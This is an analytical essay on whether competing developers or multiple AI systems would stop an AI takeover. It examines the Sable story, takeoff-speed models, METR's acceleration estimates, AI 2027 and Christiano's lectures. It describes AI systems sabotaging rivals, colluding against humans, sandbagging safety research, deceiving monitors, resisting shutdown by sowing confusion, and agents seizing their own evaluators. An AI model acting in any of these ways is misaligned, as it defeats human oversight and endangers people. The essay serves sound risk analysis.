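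Rivals are important to the plot because Sable regards them as dangerous and its attempt to deal with them leads to the pandemic, but they never fight back. No competing company discovers who ruined its training run, and no military laboratory uses its own AI to expose Sable. The nearest thing to an AI on humanity's side is the open-source model used by the researcher whom the authorities blame for the outbreak. According to the logs, it repeatedly warned him against his plan, but he went ahead anyway.

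The story as written also depends on a sizeable lead over competitors. Sable starts to sabotage them about five months after Sable-mini's release. A competitor only three months behind would have had a system like Sable before the sabotage began. That system might have noticed the theft of computing power, joined forces with Sable or started its own takeover. Any of these would have changed the plot, but whether the story would still have ended the same way depends on arguments that Yudkowsky and Soares make outside it.

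### What the story is meant to prove

According to SuperSummary, Yudkowsky and Soares say in a closing note that Galvanic's precautions, Sable's methods and the story's timing are illustrations rather than forecasts. Their only prediction is that humanity has no chance against superintelligent AI if development continues in a competitive arms race, so the prediction assumes rival developers.

Proponents of these scenarios compare facing a superintelligence to playing chess against Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even without being able to predict its moves. But a player who could consult another strong chess program would have a much better chance of a draw. So the analogy only supports predicting an AI victory if humanity has no comparable help. Critics who ask about rivals want to see that assumption defended.

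In the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons. A story with one such AI is easier to write, since a story with several would need distracting details about factions and their politics. They also think having only one is realistic. They point out that AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap, was basically alone in its class when it appeared, and that ChatGPT was too. They also argue that similar systems can have very different effects. A nuclear chain reaction in which each neutron produces 0.98 new ones looks much like one in which each produces 1.02. But if each starts with a thousand neutrons, after 500 generations the first has almost certainly died out and the second has about 20 million.

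The comparison shows how one developer could cross an important threshold while its competitors were just short of it, but not that they would stay short of it. A second reactor that reached 1.02 a month later would explode too. Yudkowsky and Soares note that other companies caught up with ChatGPT, and Sable needs three years to become superintelligent. Sable would benefit from a lead like ChatGPT's only if it slowed everyone else down, as it does in the story.

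*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says the slow pace was also deliberate, because the aim was an especially slow and comprehensible scenario among the plausible ones. Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped straight to superintelligence. Competitors would hardly matter in that version because they would have no time to respond. The slower version gives the rest of the world more chances to intervene, which leaves more to explain.

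Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't depend on there being only one AI system. They think it makes little difference in the later stages whether one AI or a group of them takes power at humanity's expense. Sable, the lone AI in their scenario, is therefore partly a best guess and partly a simplification.

### What happens if there are many

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that several AI systems would be just as bad for humans as one. They consider it hard to predict whether one system would come to dominate. One might gain control through a breakthrough, or several might build a joint successor to represent all their goals. They argue that even if many AI systems lived together under something like law and property rights, those systems would have no reason to include humans. Someone who takes eggs from a hen doesn't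 get a reputation among other people as a thief, and AI systems could likewise respect one another's property without respecting ours. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI systems to be able to verify one another's trustworthiness in ways that humans couldn't.

For similar reasons, Yudkowsky and Soares reject plans to set AI systems against one another. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they compare such plans to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by keeping them divided into factions. The children could offer treasure to anyone who reported a plot, but this would work only until the sociopaths realised that they could take the treasure for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the pressure to collude would be greatest when humans came close to building an aligned superintelligence, since the misaligned systems would then be about to lose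 their last chance at power.

In both analogies, none of the powerful parties cares about the weak ones. If some did, the result might be different. A few honest adults in the city could warn the children and might help them stay in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this briefly, saying that coordinating AI systems would leave nothing for humans "unless one of them already cares about us". Their answer about rivals therefore depends on their argument about alignment, that nobody knows how to build an AI system that cares about humans. A reader who thinks some developers will succeed, even if others fail, has no reason to accept that many AI systems would be as dangerous as one.

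*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* accepts that unsophisticated AI could fix many superficial security flaws, but argues that an AI able to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost certainly be dangerous itself. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping for perfect protection. It matters less if defenders only have to make an attack slow, expensive or easy to notice, especially against a system like Sable, which is well short of superintelligence for most of the story.

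### Reviewers and replies

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book, accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular preference for human survival could probably kill everyone. But the reviewer wishes that Yudkowsky and Soares had done much more to spell out and defend the other assumptions behind their case. Their full answer about rivals does appear only in the supplement, not in the story.

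Other readers have objected that Sable wins by crossing a threshold beyond which no human precaution works. They argue that if AI systems improved more evenly, developers would meet many weaker scheming systems first, and competitors would have similar systems by the time a dangerous one appeared. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a threshold is their best guess and that their argument would hold without one. They also gave Galvanic precautions, including AI supervisors and traps to catch misbehaviour, "to provide a challenge to Sable", so that it wouldn't seem to win only through human carelessness.

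Readers have also asked why thousands of copies of Sable should act as one. Two copies of Stockfish can play against each other, and copies in different places receive different information. The story's explanation is that Sable's thoughts during the mathematical run train later copies to coordinate. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares count any number of copies as one AI if they don't seriously compete with one another. That definition doesn't establish whether real copies would cooperate so reliably. If some copies reported the others to Galvanic, Sable would have equally capable opponents from the start.

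Yudkowsky and Soares simplify the opposition in their story and argue separately that more AI systems wouldn't save humanity. In that argument, they assume that none of those systems would side with humans, a claim they defend as part of their case that alignment is too hard.

| Text | Rivals | What removes them | Role of their absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, takeover story | No competing developers; opposing machines get a brief mention | The system's strike destroys the machines | Condition of an if-then claim |
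| *Superintelligence*, wider argument | Present | A takeoff shorter than the leader's head start; in a slow takeoff they remain | Conclusion if takeoff is fast; none in the multipolar chapter |
| *AGI Ruin* | Present, mostly as a further danger | Nothing; other superintelligences cooperate against humanity | Conclusion, with thin support where the defenders are weaker AI systems |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable story | Present but behind | Sabotage and a pandemic | Simplification |
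| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wider argument | Possible | Nothing; they reach agreements that exclude humans | None, provided that no powerful AI system cares about humans |

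## Whether a lead can grow until rivals stop mattering

Bostrom expects a single winner only if the takeoff is short compared with the leader's head start. Other writers argue that even if the takeoff lasts longer than a few weeks, a head start of a few months can grow until the other developers no longer matter, provided AI progress keeps speeding up enough. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made this argument informally.

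### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose a follower retraces the leader's path four months later. The follower's AI is as capable today as the leader's was four months ago, so the leader's AI is more capable by whatever factor it has improved in those four months. That factor goes up if the leader's growth rate is rising, stays the same if the rate is constant, and goes down if the rate is falling.

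Under exponential growth the rate is constant. If capability doubles every d months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(4/d).

If two developers' capabilities grow exponentially at the same rate and one is four months ahead, the ratio between them stays constant, so the leader doesn't increase it by waiting. The ratio is 2 if capability doubles every four months, 16 if it doubles every month, and about 1,000 if it doubles every 12 days. Exponential growth can leave the follower too far behind to compete, but only if the doubling time is far shorter than the gap between the two developers.

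Under linear growth, capability rises by the same amount every month, so the leader stays ahead by a fixed amount. That lead matters less as both systems improve, because the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's falls towards 1.

Under hyperbolic growth, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The curve becomes steeper and steeper and, on paper, reaches infinity on a particular date. If the leader has T months to go before that date, the follower has T + 4. In the simplest version, capability is inversely proportional to the time remaining, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

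(T + 4)/T.

The table compares the three kinds of growth. In each case the leader has doubled its capability over the past four months, so it starts out twice as capable as the follower.

| Growth | Ratio at the start | After 3 months | After 3.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Exponential, doubling every four months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hyperbolic, reaching infinity after four months | 2 | 5 | 41 |

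Nobody could tell these cases apart at the start from the size of the lead.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that people who use models in which capability becomes infinite at a critical date expect those models to stop fitting reality before then. Capability could still rise enormously while a model fits well.

All three kinds of growth come from one equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is capability, k is a constant and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Growth is linear if r = 0, exponential if r = 1 and hyperbolic if r is greater than 1. The last row of the table uses r = 2. With r = 1.5 and the same four months to go, its ratios would be 4, 25 and 1,681.

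In one economic model that the essay discusses, AI does the research and A measures how efficiently the AI runs, so raising A is like hiring more researchers. But researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and good ideas become harder to find. The model sets r = 1 + λ − β, where λ is higher if extra researchers add more and β is higher if ideas run out faster. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β.

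The essay focuses mainly on how long each round of improvement takes, which it calls the generation time. A developer usually has to design, train and test one system before that system can help build the next. In the hyperbolic row of the table, the leader's next doubling takes two months at the start, about two weeks once the ratio reaches 5, and a day and a half once it reaches 41. The leader can't keep to that schedule if each round takes three months. The essay proves that capability can grow towards infinity only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which its author thinks is highly unlikely.

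The follower can still fall further behind, because growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. The essay treats this kind of growth as the default for AI that improves itself in separate steps. Suppose that successive generations multiply capability by 2, then 4, then 16. A follower one generation behind is then behind by a factor of 2, then 4, then 16. The essay warns that recursive self-improvement therefore makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Some improvements might not need a new training run, since an AI system could rewrite the software around a model and test the result the same day.

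### The arguments over takeoff

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a shared blog in 2008 about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013.

Yudkowsky thought that one project's lead could grow until rivals stopped mattering. Human brains differ fairly little from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have been to the Moon. He expected an AI system that could rewrite its own thinking to make a similar jump. Its discoveries would also make it cleverer, which no company has achieved by inventing a better product. Rivals would struggle to use those discoveries because their own systems would work differently inside.

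Hanson expected even very advanced AI to remain part of a wider economy. He thought intelligence comes mostly from a huge stock of knowledge and skills, and much less from a few insights about design. Many teams would build up that stock and trade parts of it, so a project that tried to do everything alone would fall behind. He also pointed out that farming and industry each made the world economy grow far faster without giving the first people to adopt them control over everyone else.

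So far, events look more like what Hanson described. Several companies have built similar systems within months of one another by training them on enormous amounts of text. But Yudkowsky was describing what would happen once AI did its own research without people. That hasn't happened yet, so the competition of the past few years doesn't refute him.

Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that progress would be continuous. He expected that before anyone builds an AI system that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Companies will then invest heavily in the technology, he argued, and several of them will be close behind when the stronger system arrives. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That would still be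 extremely fast, since doubling now takes about two decades or more.

Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He thought the importance of a lead depends on how much progress it contains, not how many months it lasts. If technology advances ten times faster than usual, a project that is six months ahead has a lead equal to five years of progress at the usual pace.

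Christiano now expects progress that could make Kokotajlo's point important very soon. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that superintelligence had perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers didn't slow down. A summary of the interview by thezvi, a blog about AI, also mentions the possibility of ten years of AI progress in one year. At that speed, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. This is consistent with Christiano's earlier argument, because very fast progress can still be continuous, but it means that continuity doesn't guarantee followers will stay competitive.

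### Is progress speeding up?

How far a leader can pull away depends partly on how much a better AI system speeds up work on the next one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a series of models to identify the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

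Suppose that AI algorithms become 1% more efficient. AI systems then become more capable and find further improvements faster. If the pace of improvement rises by less than 1%, the growth rate falls gradually toward zero. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If it rises by more than 1%, the growth rate rises.

Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate from public data. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. On this estimate, the feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration, though it has been getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates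 AI systems, two of the paper's authors say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Even if acceleration begins, it may not last. Cunningham and colleagues consider a process with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each part takes an hour of computing. If AI makes one part 100 times faster, the whole process still takes just over an hour, so its speed has slightly less than doubled. For progress to continue, AI would have to improve the other part as well. Shortages of data, computing power for experiments or human judgement could have a similar effect. A leader that hit such a bottleneck would speed up only temporarily, and its followers could catch up by repeating its improvements.

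Some evidence now comes from inside a leading company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR staff spent eleven weeks there interviewing researchers and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that the company didn't achieve this by increasing its training compute more quickly. The blog thezvi quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

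METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as each person in it. If a researcher writes code 12 times faster but still waits a week for an experiment, the project barely moves faster during that week.

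METR's estimate of the acceleration also varied from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR might have overestimated the acceleration because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models and found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

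If METR's central estimate is right, a four-month lead now equals nearly eight months of progress at the old pace. METR's plausible range puts it between about five and twelve months. This makes a lead more valuable, but rivals still matter. If progress doubles in speed once and then stays at the new speed, followers fall further behind during the change and then keep the same relative distance. The lead keeps growing only if progress keeps accelerating. METR saw no clear evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

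In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thinks it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, and METR heard of only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. So the study shows that people and AI make progress faster together, but not how quickly AI would progress on its own.

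### How far behind are the rivals?

The growth comparison assumes a four-month lag, which is realistic for some recent races. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 on mathematics and coding tests. Later that year, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best models with openly available weights trailed the best models overall by about three months on average.

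A short lag can still be a large lead if progress speeds up, since three months at twice the old pace bring as much progress as six months did before. Public comparisons can also understate or overstate a company's lead because they may miss companies' best unreleased systems. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and METR's estimate of the company's acceleration was higher than an earlier published estimate, partly because METR included data from new models.

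The comparison also assumes that every follower speeds up just as the leader did. METR's data raise some doubt about this, because METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. If the other companies are speeding up less than Anthropic, their lag will grow in months as well as in capability. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two other explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

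A company with a growing lead might not keep it. A competitor could find a better training method, or buy more computing power, and overtake the leader before any AI system was capable enough to take over. A takeover depends on who is ahead when a system becomes that capable, and by how much.

### Why rivals may not sit still

Followers don't have to repeat all the leader's work. They know which goals are achievable, can hire people who have worked for the leader, and can read whatever it publishes. They can also train their models on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation). In the hyperbolic example, the leader is five times as capable as the follower with one month to go. If copying had halved the follower's lag to two months, the leader would be only three times as capable.

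Anthropic is concerned about copying, and told METR that it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly wrote that publishing the causes of the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, and that the information was commercially sensitive. But secrecy will not help much if the leader's advantage comes from an idea that other researchers can easily find for themselves.

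A rival could also steal the model's weights. It would then have the leader's capability at the time of the theft, but not the staff and computing power needed to improve the model as quickly. Christiano told Patel that security at leading companies isn't strong enough. He worries that if a developer built a very powerful system and delayed using it for safety reasons, someone might steal the system or the methods behind it. The developer would then be in a close race. According to thezvi, it seems impossible to protect a model from a determined state if it runs on several companies' clouds, and very hard even if it stays inside one company.

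If someone steals the leading company's model, the company has a rival again, but its AI may not. If the model is misaligned, the thief has a copy of the same misaligned system. The two copies might compete for their owners or work together against them. A stolen model might help humanity if the thief could retrain it or discover its hidden goals, but a thief in a hurry has little reason to try.

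States could also interfere with the leader directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would stand by while another developed a superintelligence, because its owner might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it finished. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and hope that the threat alone would stop states from racing for dominance.

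On this argument, a large lead is partly self-defeating, because rivals have more reason to attack a project the further it pulls ahead. But they have to notice in time. In the hyperbolic example, the leader goes from twice to five times the follower's capability in three months, and much of the improvement could come from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. A government may act too late if it waits for proof, but acting on suspicion may start a war over an ordinary research project. Rendall and colleagues' point about nuclear weapons applies mostly to open attacks. Covert sabotage is less likely to provoke retaliation, but it may delay a project by only a few weeks.

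Sabotage also works best against a system in a known place. Once an AI system has secretly copied itself onto computers in many countries, destroying its developer's data centre would no longer remove it. Deterrence might therefore stop developers from building a dangerous system, but it offers much less protection after one escapes.

### From a lead to control

The ratios in the table depend on how people measure capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a program that gains 400 points multiplies its odds against a given opponent by ten. The same progress is linear when measured in Elo and exponential when measured in odds. Saying that one AI system is "41 times as capable" as another therefore means little without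 specifying what that advantage would let it do.

The leader might also be far ahead only in abilities that give it little power over its rivals. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad abilities that matter in the wider economy. An AI system could become very good at making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can check each result quickly, without becoming much better at running factories or persuading governments. Its research would then accelerate without a similar increase in most of its influence over the world. But progress in research could also eventually spread to everything else.

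The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein avoid the problem of measuring capability in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft about whether one superintelligence or several would shape the future. They compare lengths of time instead. The first power-seeking AI system wants to disable its competitors before they can protect themselves. It succeeds if

attack time < lag time + defence time,

where attack time is how long it needs to prepare and carry out its attack, lag time is how far the second system is behind, and defence time is how long the second system needs to protect itself. If the second system is four months behind and needs one more month to defend itself, the first has five months to attack.

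The model favours the leader, in that any lag is enough for the leader to win if attacking takes exactly as long as defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give examples in which the times are uncertain. If the lag averages 60 days, the attack time 6 days and the defence time 3 days, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 days, the attack time 30 days and the defence time 3 days, the probability of a single winner is about 0.3%.

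The length of the takeoff cancels out of the inequality because both systems go through a takeoff of the same length before they can attack or defend. This seems to contradict Bostrom, who thought the speed of the takeoff was crucial, but speed can still matter indirectly. If the leader keeps improving rapidly, it may need less time to attack, while the follower is still four months behind. A slow takeoff may also give the follower more time to copy the leader, which shortens the lag.

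The model assumes that an effective attack exists, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as an action that permanently disempowers anyone who hasn't prepared a defence. It leaves open only how long the attack takes. Disabling every competing company and the states behind them might take years, however clever the attacker. The sceptics' point about procurement and production applies here, since physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set take time even with a better plan. An attack that uses only software could be much quicker, and most fast scenarios rely on something like this for their early stages.

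The time available also limits what a leader can gain from extreme growth. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* points out that accelerating growth is always part of an S-curve, which flattens as a system approaches some limit. Suppose the leader improves a thousandfold and then reaches its limit. It is far ahead for a while, but a follower on the same path reaches the limit four months later, and the ratio between them returns to 1. Before then, the leader has to turn its temporary advantage into lasting control by sabotaging the follower, seizing its computers or persuading its owners to stop.

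A four-month lead could be plenty for a system that can break into any computer and that nobody suspects, but it would be very little for one that first has to build its own chip factories. The leader also has to deal with every serious competitor in that time, including any that have kept their best systems secret, because any competitor it misses can still catch up.

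## Scenarios with competing developers and many AI systems

Some takeover scenarios begin with several developers of similar strength and describe how humans lose control anyway. AI systems might seize power together, or exploit divisions among the people trying to stop them. Humans might also lose control without anyone seizing power, as companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI systems to avoid falling behind their rivals.

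### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. He also presents the familiar argument that a superintelligence could hack software around the world, manipulate people, get rich quickly and invent weapons that no army could withstand, but he doesn't think the danger depends on any of these abilities.

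There would be so many because training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Suppose that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so a copy needs about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations to run for a year. The computing that went into training could therefore run

10³⁰ / (3.2 × 10²¹) ≈ 300 million

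copies for a year. Karnofsky's own figure is several hundred million, which is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. He imagines the copies earning money, recruiting human allies with tricks, threats or sincere promises, and setting up defended sites where they can run their own computers.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing training takes. In the August 2026 *Ryan Greenblatt* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic's Mythos had used a little over a thousand times as much training compute as GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ operations. If a human-level system took that much to train and each copy still needed 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same calculation would give about 100,000 copies. That many tireless hackers would be very dangerous, but they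 wouldn't outnumber an army. Their number could grow quickly, though, because a developer can buy more computers and isn't limited to those it used for training.

Karnofsky himself raises the objection that if many companies and governments have powerful AI, they would keep one another in check. He thinks this is a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about AI. But he argues that it fails if AI systems as a group want something different from what humans want and are willing to work together to get it. The contest would then be between all the AI systems and all the humans, regardless of which company was running which copy.

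This argument for the insufficiency premise relies on a large assumption, that the AI systems would collude. Two developers could each build a misaligned system without the two systems having compatible goals. Even systems with compatible goals would have to organise a revolt without any of them reporting it. Karnofsky's scenario has many developers but only two sides in the fight, so whether rival developers make a difference depends on whether their systems would collude.

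The researcher Carl Shulman described a similar problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. Having AI systems police one another gives no protection if all of them would join a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same objection to such plans.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover, but he doubts that people could use them to prevent it. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see that others will fight too. So even if AI systems policed one another well for years, that would be only weak evidence that they would keep doing so when a takeover looked likely to succeed.

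### *AI 2027* and a two-month gap

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China concentrates its AI work in a single project and steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models, which keeps DeepCent close behind.

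OpenBrain later builds Agent-4, a system that does most of the company's research and has goals of its own. An older and weaker system, Agent-3, helps monitor it. The monitoring shows that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been holding back on purpose. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only about two months behind. The story then splits into two endings.

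In the first ending, the committee decides to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice, and each country builds robot factories and weapons because the other is doing the same. DeepCent's system is misaligned too. The two systems negotiate a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI will replace them and enforce the peace. The governments think this AI will serve them, but it serves a mixture of the two systems' goals. In 2030, when the robots no longer need people, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

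In the second ending, the committee slows development. The US government transfers most of the trailing American companies' computers to OpenBrain, which uses its larger lead to build a safer system whose reasoning people can read. DeepCent's system is still misaligned, and the two systems bargain again. This time DeepCent's system betrays the Chinese government in exchange for resources in distant parts of space. Humanity survives, but a handful of Americans end up with enormous power.

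Rivals are central to both endings of AI 2027. The first ending is unusual because the monitoring works. A weaker AI system helps people catch a stronger one, but they go ahead anyway because they fear losing the race. Kokotajlo and his colleagues therefore give a believable reason why a working safeguard might not be enough. Officials who thought a rival would have the same technology in eight weeks would find it hard to justify a six-month delay.

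The bargain between the two AI systems is harder to believe. Both would gain by avoiding a war, but each could also gain by exposing the other. DeepCent's system could have given Chinese officials proof that Agent-5 was deceiving the Americans, and China might then have won the race. It may have held back because such proof would have made the officials suspicious of their own system too. Even so, the story works only if both leading systems are misaligned and both prefer a secret deal to an accusation. In the second ending, only one of them is misaligned, and humans survive.

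*AI 2027* also involves fewer competitors as the story proceeds. Other American companies are only months behind OpenBrain, yet in the first ending they hardly affect what happens. The hundreds of thousands of copies of OpenBrain's AI behave like a single character. By the time of the treaty, only two AI systems matter, and afterwards there is only one. The smaller companies drop out of the story, and a reader could fairly ask what their AI systems were doing while the other two negotiated. In the second ending, the government merges the American projects openly and for a stated reason. Buterin has a related complaint, that the story gives everyone except the winning AI too little ability to defend themselves.

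### Why a shutdown could fail

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety, in Toronto in November 2026, and published them with Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wrote the introduction. Christiano says the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes for much better odds, but still calls the risk "exceptionally high" under realistic policies. He stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion, because there are no comparable past events from which to calculate one.

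His second lecture was about why a takeover attempt might succeed. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he expects billions of AI systems within four years if progress continues as it has since 2018. Each would outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. Wiblin lists four areas where Christiano thinks they would have an advantage over humanity: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons.

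The political advantage matters most for the question of rivals. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano saying that an AI system could recruit human allies or set groups with different aims against one another. If a government took drastic steps to shut AI down, the system could create confusion, and ordinary people might not know whether they were watching an AI out of control or a government or technology company abusing AI.

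Suppose that a government orders every large data centre in the country to switch off. The companies say their systems are safe. Hospitals that rely on AI say patients will die. The opposition says the government is using an invented emergency to silence its critics. Some of these claims may be true, and the people making them may be sincere. An AI system trying to avoid being switched off could do a lot to obstruct the order just by helping each group make its case.

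Whoever switched off their AI systems first would also be at a disadvantage. BetaKit reports Christiano's point that not using AI is itself risky when other people, companies and countries are using it. A country that shut down its AI systems during a crisis might be unable to defend itself against hackers, or against a neighbour that had kept its own running, so each country has a reason to wait for the others to shut down first.

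Having many independent actors can therefore make a takeover either harder or easier to stop. If ten governments must all agree to a shutdown, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all do is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Now suppose that any one of the ten could stop the takeover alone, but that each has only a 10% chance of managing it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

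1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Ten weak defenders who can each act alone do better at stopping a dangerous AI system than ten willing governments that must all act together. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest when the system is already running in many countries, because stopping it would require broad agreement. The argument is weaker early on, when the system runs in one building and someone can cut the power without convincing anyone else.

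Christiano worries about rivals mostly in the period before a takeover begins. He told his audience that developers keep going because each thinks someone else will build the technology if they don't, which could produce a "race to the bottom". According to Gibbs, he considers it especially dangerous if the United States decides further development is unsafe only after an adversary has obtained the technology. The United States would then have to choose between continuing development it believes is dangerous and stopping while the adversary continues. He wants developers to slow down immediately, by not training larger and more capable models, until they have the means to slow down later.

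Christiano allows that people could have help from other AI against these systems. He expects much of AI development to become so hard to follow that people will need AI systems to measure and review other AI systems, and he worries that AI can disguise what it is doing. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. His best hope is that AI systems will work out a solution as they improve. His lectures therefore rely on the insufficiency premise and give several reasons for it. The reasons to expect human opponents to be divided are stronger than the reasons to expect every AI helper to fail, because it is harder for an AI to disguise its work from an equally capable reviewer.

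### From cheating to seizing power

In Christiano's account, an AI takeover begins with cheating. Developers train AI systems to get high scores, and a system may discover that the surest way to get one is to control whatever does the scoring. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their own evaluation. Wiblin describes this in the introduction as following nearly the same course as a takeover attempt. However, the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim for complete control.

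In his commentary on the Patel interview, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that many people disagree with Christiano's claim that an AI taking over its own scoring could snowball, but he finds the claim plausible. If people would react badly to discovering what the AI had done, it might secretly take control of the whole company to protect its position, and then keep going. Mowshowitz also lists better outcomes. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, or it might hold back because of the risks or consequences. People might also notice the problem while they could still fix it.

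Greenblatt and Patel had a similar disagreement in August 2026. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031, and his median guess is that four or five years' worth of progress would follow within one year. Patel says the result could be tens of billions of superintelligences. After Greenblatt described how things could go wrong, they argued at length over whether cheating of the Hugging Face kind would grow into superintelligences teaming up to take over the world.

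Cheating on a test explains cooperation among agents in one developer's evaluation better than cooperation between rival developers' systems. A thousand agents working on the same test can all benefit from controlling the scorer, but an AI system at one company gains nothing obvious when a system at another company gets a high score. The two systems might still help each other escape their overseers, but they would have to make that deal deliberately, with no existing relationship. A takeover that starts with cheating therefore needs an extra step, such as this deal, before rival developers' systems would join it, and other AI systems are most likely to get in the way at that step.

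### How competition can push humans out

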